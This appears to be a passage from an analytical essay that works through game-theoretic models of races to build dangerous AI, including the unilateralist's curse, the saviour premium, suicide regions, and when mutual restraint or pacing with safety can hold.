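An example in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows how far this helps. Each actor sees either a green light, meaning that the initiative is good, or a red one, and the light is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are five actors, and good and bad initiatives are equally common. If everybody acts on a green light, an actor that sees green can make a difference only if the other four have seen red. The initiative then has only a 1 in 28 chance of being good, so the actor should hold back. But if everybody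 held back for this reason, an actor could not infer from the others' restraint what they had seen, so it could trust its green light again.

The solution is for each actor to act on a green light only some of the time, about 43% if there are five actors. A bad initiative then goes ahead 43% of the time instead of 76%, while the group misses a good one 14% of the time instead of almost never. Averaged over good and bad initiatives, the group is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 38% if everyone acts on a green light. But a single actor deciding for the group would be wrong only 25% of the time, and a majority vote only 10%. So even perfectly rational actors would gain from an agreement on who decides.

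Real people do not seem to be this careful. In a well-known experiment, a buyer makes an offer for a company that is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its value. Suppose the company is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the seller. An offer of 60 succeeds only if the company is worth 60 or less to the seller, which means 30 on average, or 45 to the buyer. The buyer therefore loses 15 on average when the seller accepts. According to Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, buyers in such experiments offer far too much.

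Cohen and Li also report that the winner's curse persists in laboratory auctions even when the stakes are high and the bidders are moderately experienced, and fades only with a great deal of practice. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts, did no better than students. Cohen and Li note that many important decisions, such as buying a particular company, happen only once. An actor deciding whether to deploy a shared-outcome technology would have even less chance to learn from its mistakes.

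Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will test for them. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most when a disaster would be rare but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. Armstrong's examples include laboratory work on flu viruses that might escape, and future AI. The curse therefore still applies to most shared-outcome technologies, because their worst failures are extreme and nobody can count on a later stage to catch them.

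Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people who acted alone have often done great good, and that there is already plenty of pressure to conform. The examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein accepts that weapons technology requires care, but thinks that its dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem.

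Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. In the same version, they suggest that humanity may have been lucky. If all the bets on science and innovation depended on the same underlying facts, a long run of successes would be more like winning one bet than hundreds.

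When everyone shares a technology's outcome, the size of the failures matters more than how often people succeed. Nine successes that each gain 10 do not make up for one disaster that loses 100. Semmelweis and Tubman also took risks, but neither used a technology that could have harmed everyone if they were wrong.

### How an inflated safety estimate makes a false case for control

Tan connects the curse with the saviour premium, the extra value of control to an actor that believes its rival would be less safe, but the two involve different mistakes. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, it makes no difference who undertakes the initiative, so if a rival is certain to go ahead, an actor that wrongly thinks the initiative is good does no extra harm by going first. The saviour premium exists only if it matters who goes ahead. An actor that claims the premium can be right that the technology is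 dangerous but wrong that its rival would be less safe.

In the earlier example with a prize of 10, a disaster cost of 100 and an investment cost of 1, an actor with a safety probability of 0.7 loses 14 by taking control from a rival whose probability is 0.9. If the actor wrongly believes that its own probability is also 0.9, it expects to gain 8. An overestimate of 13 percentage points would be enough to make taking control look worthwhile.

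Each percentage point by which the actor overestimates its own safety adds 1.1 to the apparent value of control, or 10.1 if a disaster costs 1,000. The same error therefore favors taking control more strongly when the actor fears a worse disaster. In Tan's formula, an actor that thinks it is safer than its rival would take control for a smaller prize as the disaster cost rises. An actor that puts its own safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8 would take control even if success cost it 10. With a disaster cost of 1,000, it would do so even if success cost it 110.

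The most confident actor will tend to overrate itself even if no actor is vain. Suppose that five developers all have a true safety probability of 0.8. Each knows this about the others but estimates its own probability with a typical error of five percentage points, as likely to be too low as too high. On average, the most confident of the five will overrate itself by 5.8 points. If it has no interest in the prize and wants only to prevent a disaster that would mean a loss of 100, control will seem to be worth 4.8 when it is really worth −1. The developer with the strongest sincere reason to take over would then be the one that overrates itself most.

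If developers do differ in safety, the most confident one may well be safer, but probably by less than it thinks. Suppose their true safety and their errors in estimating it follow bell curves of equal width. A developer that rates itself ten points above average should then expect to be only five points above. If its rival has the average safety of 0.8, the developer's best estimate of its own safety falls from 0.9 to 0.85, which lowers the value of control from 18 to 12.5. Control is still worthwhile in this case, but the saviour premium is halved.

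### What an actor needs to know about the others

An actor's confidence is weak evidence that it is right, because actors that go ahead by mistake are confident too. The actor needs to know why the others have held back. A rival's choice not to deploy a working system is some evidence of danger, unless the rival had another reason, such as having less to gain. If the rival has not deployed because its system does not work yet, the delay is not evidence of danger or safety.

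The actor also needs to know whether the others reached their views independently. Suppose that four actors, each right 75% of the time, judge a technology unsafe, and a fifth, right 95% of the time, judges it safe. If the technology was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand and all five judgements are independent, the chance that it is safe is only 19%. The fifth actor would need to be right about 99% of the time for the technology to be more likely safe than unsafe. But if the other four all relied on the same test, their views count as one, and the chance that the technology is safe rises to 86%.

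If an actor has seen all the evidence behind the others' refusals and can weigh it at least as well as they did, the refusals give the actor no further reason to doubt its own judgment. If the actor has further evidence that the technology is safe, it may have good reason to disagree, though it would first have to ask why that evidence has not persuaded anyone else.

If a rival would otherwise go ahead, the actor needs to compare its own safety with the rival's, which it cannot do by testing only its own system. Both systems would have to take the same tests, preferably run by somebody with no stake in the outcome, and the difference in their results would have to be larger than the likely error. If the rival's safety probability is 0.9, the actor in the earlier example gains from control only if its own is above about 0.83. An estimate of 0.88 that could be ten points too high is not enough,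 because the true value could be 0.78.

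## How a contest for control raises the danger

The calculations so far use a fixed safety probability for each actor. In a race, that probability depends on how long the actors think they can wait, so trying to win control can make the technology more dangerous.

Under Tan's formula for safety research, a team with a learning rate of 0.5 per year needs about 4.6 years to reach a safety probability of 0.9. Suppose the team has one equally skilled rival, with V = 10, D = 100 and I = 1. If a race halves the time each side spends on safety, the probability falls to 0.68.

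| What happens | Actor's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The actor deploys without a race | −2 |
| The rival deploys without a race | −10 |
| The actor wins a race | −25.8 |
| The rival wins a race | −31.6 |

Once the race has begun, winning is 5.8 better than losing. But an actor that starts the race and wins it is 15.8 worse off than if it had left the technology to an unhurried rival. The formula for the value of control compares only winning with losing, so it leaves out the effect of starting the race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a government that speeds up may help create the hurried rival it fears.

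### The prize at which actors deploy

Tan describes the race with two thresholds for the size of the prize. At the preemption threshold, leading and following are equally good, and above it each side would rather deploy than come second. With S as the follower's share of the prize, this threshold is

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

At the survival threshold, deploying has an expected value of zero once the leader counts its own loss in a disaster:

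(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

If I is 1, π is 0.9, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold is about 1.1 and the survival threshold about 12.2. Three possible prizes show what happens on either side of them:

| Prize | Leading | Following | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.1 | −10 | Neither side wants to go first |
| 10 | −2 | −10 | Both want to go first, at an expected loss |
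| 15 | 2.5 | −10 | Both want to go first, at an expected gain |

Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, each side deploys because it expects the other to, though both would prefer that neither did.

In Tan's model the prize changes over time, and Tan expects it to grow very fast as AI improves. If both sides deploy as soon as leading becomes the better choice, the race ends when the prize reaches 1.1. Leading is then worth 1 − 10 − 1, or −10, the same as following, because the competition to be first has used up the whole advantage of winning. If the prize doubled every year, it would take about three and a half more years to reach the survival threshold of 12.2, or less if safety research lowered that threshold. Tan expects a leader to wait for the survival threshold if it knows its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time.

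A larger disaster does not delay the race. With D at 200, the survival threshold rises to 23.3 while the preemption threshold stays at 1.1, so the suicide region widens. Actors still deploy above 1.1, as they did before, but more of those deployments are bad bets.

News that the technology is less safe than people thought has only slightly more effect. If π falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the preemption threshold rises from 1.1 to 2, while the survival threshold rises from 12.2 to 102.

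Tan's paper contains two slips in this part of the algebra, though neither changes the conclusion. It states that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold grows with D, but that difference is negative and falls as D rises. The survival threshold minus the preemption threshold grows instead, by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each unit of D, or about 0.11 here.

The paper also states that the region exists when D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). This cannot be right, because it depends on V and neither threshold does. Setting the preemption threshold below the survival threshold gives

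D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

for any S below one half. With S at zero, every positive D is enough. The printed condition answers a different question, which is whether a particular prize falls short of the survival threshold when S is zero. A prize of 10, for example, does so if D is above 80.

Sharing the prize eliminates the region only if the shares are almost equal. With these numbers, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize. The preemption threshold would then be 23.3, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together.

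Tan's result depends on the follower suffering the leader's disaster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies whose losses are less shared. Each can release its AI product early to win a larger share of the market, or wait and test it first. A company whose product proves unsafe pays for part of the harm and can withdraw the product. When the risk is low, competition can push both companies to release too early. At higher risks, competition can instead discourage early release, because each company wants the other to try the market first. If the risk is high enough, neither releases early, with or without competition.

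Choi and colleagues also find that premature release is more likely when the two products are similar. Going first is most valuable if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there would be no competitor to get ahead of. If one product is safe, a similar one is more likely to be safe too.

### When the least careful developer decides

Tan expects D to drop out of the comparison however many players there are. But the number of rivals can still affect how careful each one is. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, compares such rivals to criminal gangs in a city. Each gang gains on the others by being more violent, but if any gang passes a level of violence that none of them knows in advance, the government cracks down on them all.

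In the model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the limits on its technology. Call this choice x. A higher x makes the technology stronger, but there is a critical level at which it causes a disaster for everyone. Nobody knows that level, only the probability that it lies below any given x. If no disaster happens, developer i wins the prize with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α),

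where N is the number of developers and α measures how much strength matters. A developer that is 10% stronger than its only rival wins 55% of the time if α is 2, and 95% of the time if α is 30.

The danger depends only on the highest x that any developer chooses. A developer with tighter limits than a rival can therefore loosen them to match the rival's, which improves its chance of winning without adding any risk. Every developer reasons this way, so in equilibrium they all choose the same x, even if some care much less about winning.

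That x depends on the developer that values the prize most. At any common level, this developer has the most to gain by going a little further, and the others then have to follow. The level is stable only if this developer no longer wants to go beyond it.

A lone developer wins the prize whatever limits it chooses, so it has no reason to accept any risk. Competition changes this abruptly. Suppose the chance of a disaster equals x, V is 10, D is 100, and α is 2. With two equally eager developers, the chance of a disaster is 4.5% in the safest equilibrium. Unopposed control would be worth 10, and a 50% chance of control with no danger would be worth 5, but each developer in the contest can expect only 0.2.

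If α is 3, the danger is 6.7% and each developer can expect −2, which is worse than letting a lone rival have the prize. If α is 30, the danger rises to 42%. Polborn shows that when strength matters enough, all developers abandon their limits entirely, even if the prize is tiny compared with the disaster.

Caution by one developer does not help much. If one developer values the prize at 10 and the other at 1, the danger is 4.5%, compared with 0.5% if both valued it at 1. These are the best outcomes the contest allows. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to abandon all limits, because a developer that alone showed restraint would lose strength without making anybody safer.

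In this model, a developer that loses to a rival misses out on the prize but suffers no other harm. If each developer instead thought a rival's safe victory was half as bad as a disaster, the danger with two developers and α at 2 would rise from 4.5% to 27%.

Polborn finds that a third developer makes the contest safer, provided that no developer values the prize more than it fears the disaster. With α at 2, becoming 1% stronger raises a developer's chance of winning by half a percentage point against one equal rival, but by less than a fifth of a point against nine. The expected harm from recklessness hardly changes, because the disaster would be just as bad for the developer in both cases. Developers therefore have less reason to be reckless as the number of rivals grows, and the danger is greatest when there are only two.

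### When speed takes resources from safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

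They also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a company, but the companies race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's reason for deploying inside the suicide region, but here the number of competitors determines whether companies are in that position.

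A small change to the example from Polborn's model shows how extra rivals can make a race more dangerous. The prize, disaster cost and contest stay the same, with α at 2, but x is now the share of its budget that a company spends on speed, and the chance of a disaster equals the winner's x instead of the highest x. This version leaves out much of what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study, including the size of the budgets and when AGI arrives.

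| Number of developers | Danger if the least careful one decides it | Danger if the winner decides it | Expected value of winning when the winner decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 10.8% | −1.9 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.7% | −4.0 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 14.1% | −5.5 |

In the last column, the critical number lies between two and three. With three companies, even the winner can expect to lose 1.9, but a company whose rival wins can expect to lose 10.8, so all three keep racing.

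The two columns for danger move in opposite directions because the two cases differ in when a developer's carelessness endangers the developer itself. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond the others raises the danger for itself whether it wins or loses. If only the winner's system matters, a developer's carelessness can hurt it only when it wins, which happens one time in ten with ten equal developers. As rivals are added, the gain from going faster shrinks, but the expected harm to the developer shrinks more.

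The second assumption fits a race that ends with the first success, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Polborn's assumption fits a technology that many developers release and keep using at the same time. If *Against racing to AGI* is right that rivals can close much of the gap with a leader, AI may be closer to Polborn's case. Resources also matter. In Polborn's model, the only drawback of caution is reduced strength, but a company with a small budget may be unable to afford both speed and safety.

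The benefit of extra rivals in Polborn's model is also smaller than a short formula in the paper suggests. The formula ensures only that no developer would gain by loosening its limits slightly. With many rivals, a developer might gain more from a large change, so Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium, which the table uses, rules that out too. The difference is small when α is 2. When α is 30, the danger with ten developers is 21% under the short formula and 34% under the full condition, compared with 42% for two developers.

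In both columns, danger rises most when a second developer joins the first. The lone developer is almost perfectly safe partly because of the assumptions, since real companies can be impatient for profit or misjudge the risk even without a rival. Neither column includes the danger that a single winner would abuse its power.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation into fewer, larger companies can reduce the danger in some circumstances. In the example, going from five companies to two lowers it from 12.7% to 8.3%. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. Below it, companies may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris. Above it, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting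 access to computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race but increase it in one with few competitors.

### Entering because one is safer

An actor that thinks it is safer than its rival has to consider how its entry would affect both of them. The earlier example, in which control was worth 18 to an actor with a safety probability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.8, assumed that neither had to hurry. Suppose instead that the rival is alone, and that a challenge would halve the time both spend on safety. The actor's probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.68, and the rival's from 0.8 to 0.55.

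The actor would still be safer than its rival, and control would be worth more once the race began than before. But even if the actor were certain to win, its expected outcome would be −25.8, compared with −20 if it had left the rival alone. If it is certain to win, entering the race improves its expected outcome only if it loses less than about 42% of its research time. With an even chance of winning, that limit falls to about a quarter.

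If two developers are already racing, the actor cannot prevent the race by staying out, and what it can achieve by entering depends on which model is more accurate.

In Polborn's model, an actor that enters the race can't reduce the danger by being more careful, because the danger depends on the least careful developer. If the actor keeps much tighter limits than the others, its technology is weak and they can mostly ignore it. It makes the race safer only by competing as hard as they do, which reduces the danger from 4.5% to 4.1% in the example. Its own expected payoff rises from −4.5 to −0.9, mostly because it now has a chance at the prize. So an actor could have a good reason to enter, but that reason would have little to do with its claim to be more careful.

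If the risk of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is, adding a third company that behaves like the other two raises that risk from 8.3% to 10.8%. The third company still gains by entering, because its expected payoff rises from −8.3 to −7.8. The two companies already racing and people with no share in the prize are worse off. An actor that cared only about preventing a disaster should stay out if it expects to behave like its rivals.

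The result is better if the newcomer can commit to spending only 5% of its budget on speed, whatever the others do. The danger then falls slightly, from 8.3% to 8.1%, and the newcomer's expected payoff is −6.7, better than if all three had raced. Its rivals have less reason to hurry than they would against another reckless company, because beating a safer competitor makes a disaster more likely.

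This plan is hard to keep to because, once its rivals had settled on their own speeds, the newcomer could raise its expected payoff to about −5.5 by going as fast as they do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a promise of caution can slow the other companies if those companies believe it. They also suggest that some companies may support regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure to cut back on safety.

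A government could enter the race with a public project whose purpose is safety rather than profit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can lower the danger by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful. The project's budget would matter as much as its purpose. In the example, the cautious public project is so slow that it wins only about 15% of the time. With a budget three quarters larger than each rival's, it could match their speed while spending only 5% of its budget on speed, and the danger would fall to 7.5%.

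## When mutual restraint pays more than control

In the races described so far, somebody always builds the technology. If both sides can hold back, each also has to compare taking control with an outcome in which nobody builds it. When the technology is dangerous enough, even a selfish actor should prefer that outcome to controlling it alone.

### When a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. A philosophy teacher disputes this in the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Let p be the probability that the winner's system causes a disaster, W the winner's gain if it does not, and D the loss to each side in a disaster. In the earlier notation, p is 1 − π and W is the prize V, with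 no investment cost. The essay assumes that the loser loses as much as the winner gains, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both build. The expected payoffs are:

- If neither side builds, each gets 0.
- If one side builds alone, it gets (1 − p)W − pD and the other gets −(1 − p)W − pD.
- If both build, each gets −pD, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out.

Building alone is worse than mutual restraint if (1 − p)W − pD is below zero, which happens when

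p > W / (W + D).

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

If the rival builds, however, building is always better than refraining, by (1 − p)W. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. With W at 10 and D at 100, the threshold is 9.1%, and an actor's payoffs on either side of it are:

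| What happens | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this actor builds | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both build | −5 | −20 |
| Only the rival builds | −14.5 | −28 |

At 5%, the actor does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. At 20%, it should still build if the rival does, since −20 is better than −28, but it should refrain if the rival refrains.

This is consistent with Tan's finding that the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision, because that finding holds only once somebody is certain to deploy. In the table, D likewise doesn't affect the decision if the rival builds, but it does if the rival refrains. With D at 1,000 and a risk of 20%, building alone would be worth −192 instead of −12.

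Mutual restraint is possible in a stag hunt, but each side has to trust the other. Restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will refrain is above (1 − p)W/(pD). With W at 10 and D at 100, that chance must be above 90% when the risk is 10%, 57% when it is 15%, and 40% when it is 20%. The essay's threshold is therefore the lowest risk at which an agreement could hold, and countries that distrust each other would need to believe the risk is higher.

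Fear of a rival's victory also raises the amount of trust an actor needs. If losing were as bad as a disaster, an actor facing a 20% risk would have to be 79% sure that its rival would refrain, instead of 40%. The fear does not change the threshold for p, because an actor that builds alone cannot lose the race.

The essay assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, building in reply to a rival adds to the danger. Suppose each system has an independent 20% risk of causing a disaster, so the total risk is 36% when both sides build. Building in reply is then worth −36 and refraining is worth −28, so each side should refrain whatever the other does. The essay's author makes the same point, without these numbers, in reply to a reader.

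Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as the usual case for racing assumes, then a race is very dangerous because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor.

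The dilemma returns under other assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both choose sabotage if they play only once.

### Restraint as slower development

Restraint can also mean building the technology more carefully. Abraham and colleagues take it as certain that one of two countries will develop AGI, and ask whether each will keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Their model has four quantities:

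- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace wins against one that accelerates, and is below one half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a coordination game with two equilibria, like a stag hunt, if it is smaller. With invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 12, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 20.

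Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If one country accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on. Suppose that the interim returns are the same at either pace, and let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Their condition for cooperation then reduces to

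h(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

With c at 10, this holds as long as h is below 83%, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains from accelerating only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but accelerating commits both countries to the more dangerous path. If the rival needs several rounds to notice, h becomes the chance that AGI arrives within those rounds.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and maximises safety. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances are lower if its rival races. The harm from an uncontrolled system, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

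Let a be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, a state should also pause when

C ≥ (a/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85a/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)L − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

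| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty (σ) | C at which pausing is the best reply to a pause | C at which pausing is the best reply to a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, and above the higher one both states pause. More uncertainty favours a pause because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less. A state that races against an evenly matched rival that pauses wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 68% when σ is 0.2.

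The first threshold, 1.6, is surprisingly low. At a risk of 15%, the essay's formula would require a disaster to be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The thresholds differ because a moratorium only postpones the prize, which makes it easier to accept. In the moratorium model, each of two equal states still has an even chance of winning safely, whereas mutual restraint in the essay means that nobody gets the technology.

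An unequal race can leave one state pausing alone. Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the trailing state races, and the leader still wins 62% of the time. But the trailing state, which has more to gain from cutting corners, now decides how much danger everyone faces.

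The paper argues that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Both show greater concern about the danger, but C measures the danger relative to the value of winning, and a government that has become more worried about AI may also have become more eager to win.

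### How far two firms go before they stop

In practice, developers decide again and again whether to go a little further. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this choice in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The hazard, the rate at which a disaster might occur, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but the hazard disappears once both have stopped.

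A firm should continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits from doing so exceeds the hazard. If its profits would grow by 30% a year and the hazard is 20% a year, it should continue. As the technology advances, the hazard eventually equals the gain.

Fudenberg and Koh find a lower and an upper limit on how far firms develop the technology if each firm immediately sees when the other stops. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. Competition cannot end development earlier, because in their model a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress less valuable.

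The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology was frozen at the current level. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects every further step to put it ahead. Once even this firm would stop, neither firm has a reason to go on alone, so each can stop safely, knowing the other will see this and stop too.

These limits do not make the race safe. In one of the paper's examples, the lower limit is about 1.9 units of time, when a monopolist would stop, and the upper limit is about 3.5. The chance that a disaster has already happened is 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper one. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much risk firms might accept when they count only their own future profits.

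The hazard might also continue after both firms stop, for example if the existing technology stays dangerous. Firms would then weigh the gain from advancing further against only the increase in the hazard that progress would cause. A severe but constant hazard would not stop the race, since stopping would not reduce it. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because the firms would have less future profit to protect.

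### What delay and distrust do

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms race until disaster occurs, though they could also stop together.

In one example, each firm gets 10 if both stop at once and about 1.2 if both race forever. The hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a disaster takes one unit on average to arrive. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to reach the other firm. Stopping together is so much better that even a small chance of a timely response makes stopping first worthwhile. With faster news, each firm would still rather stop second, but neither holds out for long, because it has little to gain by waiting.

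Distrust does more damage. Suppose that each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two units in the same example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
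| Above 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, and racing until disaster becomes less likely as trust rises |

These requirements are low because stopping together is so valuable in this example. If the firms discount future profits at 30% instead of 10% per unit of time, and the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the same equations give boundaries of 64% and 90%.

Faster news can also do harm. Suppose each firm in the original example sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could then destroy an agreement that a large improvement would support. If the average delay in news is above about 2.3 units, the two firms can agree to stop at the same moment. With a shorter delay, waiting is less dangerous, so each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a willing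 rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed. There is no danger at or below that level, and the hazard above it may grow with distance from it. Firms that "pace" advance together at the safe level.

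Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the lower rate at which its rival's progress reduces them. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the safe level, there are three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
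- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

If the hazard grows with distance, an average that gives more weight to the near future takes its place.

When the hazard is low, both firms expect more profit from racing together than from pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other would not make them slow down. People outside the firms may still lose a great deal, because the firms count a disaster only as an end to their own profits. When the hazard is in the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too.

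Faster progress on safety favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less speed by staying at the safe level. With α = 2 and β = 1, doubling g from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the hazard needed for pacing from 0.6 to 0.2. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safe level, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly top speed.

Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A firm that secretly races throughout the delay builds a lead of (1 − g) times the delay's length. When its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm keeps the lead and the extra profit from it until a disaster happens.

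With α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard above the safe level | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing survives any delay |

Secrecy is therefore most tempting when the danger is just high enough for pacing to be possible. With any delay, racing together is also an equilibrium at every level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their internal systems, since this would shorten the time a rival has to gain a hidden lead.

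### Why an agreement could still fail

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who objects that a country could build superintelligence in secret, leaving its rival no chance to retaliate. Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the risk of disaster were well above 50%. That figure fits the essay's model only if the harm from a disaster is no greater than the benefit of victory.

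The effect of secrecy depends on which game the countries are playing. At a 20% risk in the first table, a country that built alone would expect to lose 12 even if nobody noticed, so inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement. At a 5% risk, a country would expect to gain 4.5 by building alone in secret, so the agreement would also need penalties. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be above 9.

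An agreement that gives safety research time to reduce the risk could also restore the incentive to break the agreement. In Tan's formula for safety research, a team with a learning rate of 0.5 per year reduces the risk of a disaster for everyone to 9.1% after about 4.8 years. With the same W and D as before, the stag hunt then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would gain by breaking out despite the remaining risk.

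Sharing the eventual benefits would delay the point at which building alone becomes worthwhile. If each side expected mutual restraint to lead to a safe technology worth 5 to it, building alone would be worthwhile only at a risk below 4.5%, a level the team would reach after about 6.2 years. The essay also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that breaking out of an agreement would be too tempting, because a country a few months behind might never catch up. That fear increases the trust an agreement needs at any level of risk.

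Disagreement about the risk can prevent an agreement even if most estimates are high enough to support one. Suppose one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimistic side should build whatever the other does, and the other, expecting this, should build too. By their own estimates, the first side then expects to lose 5 and the second 20. As with the unilateralist's curse, the more optimistic side decides for both. If the true risk were 12% and each side's estimate had a typical error of three percentage points, at least one estimate would fall below the 9.1% threshold about 30% of the time.

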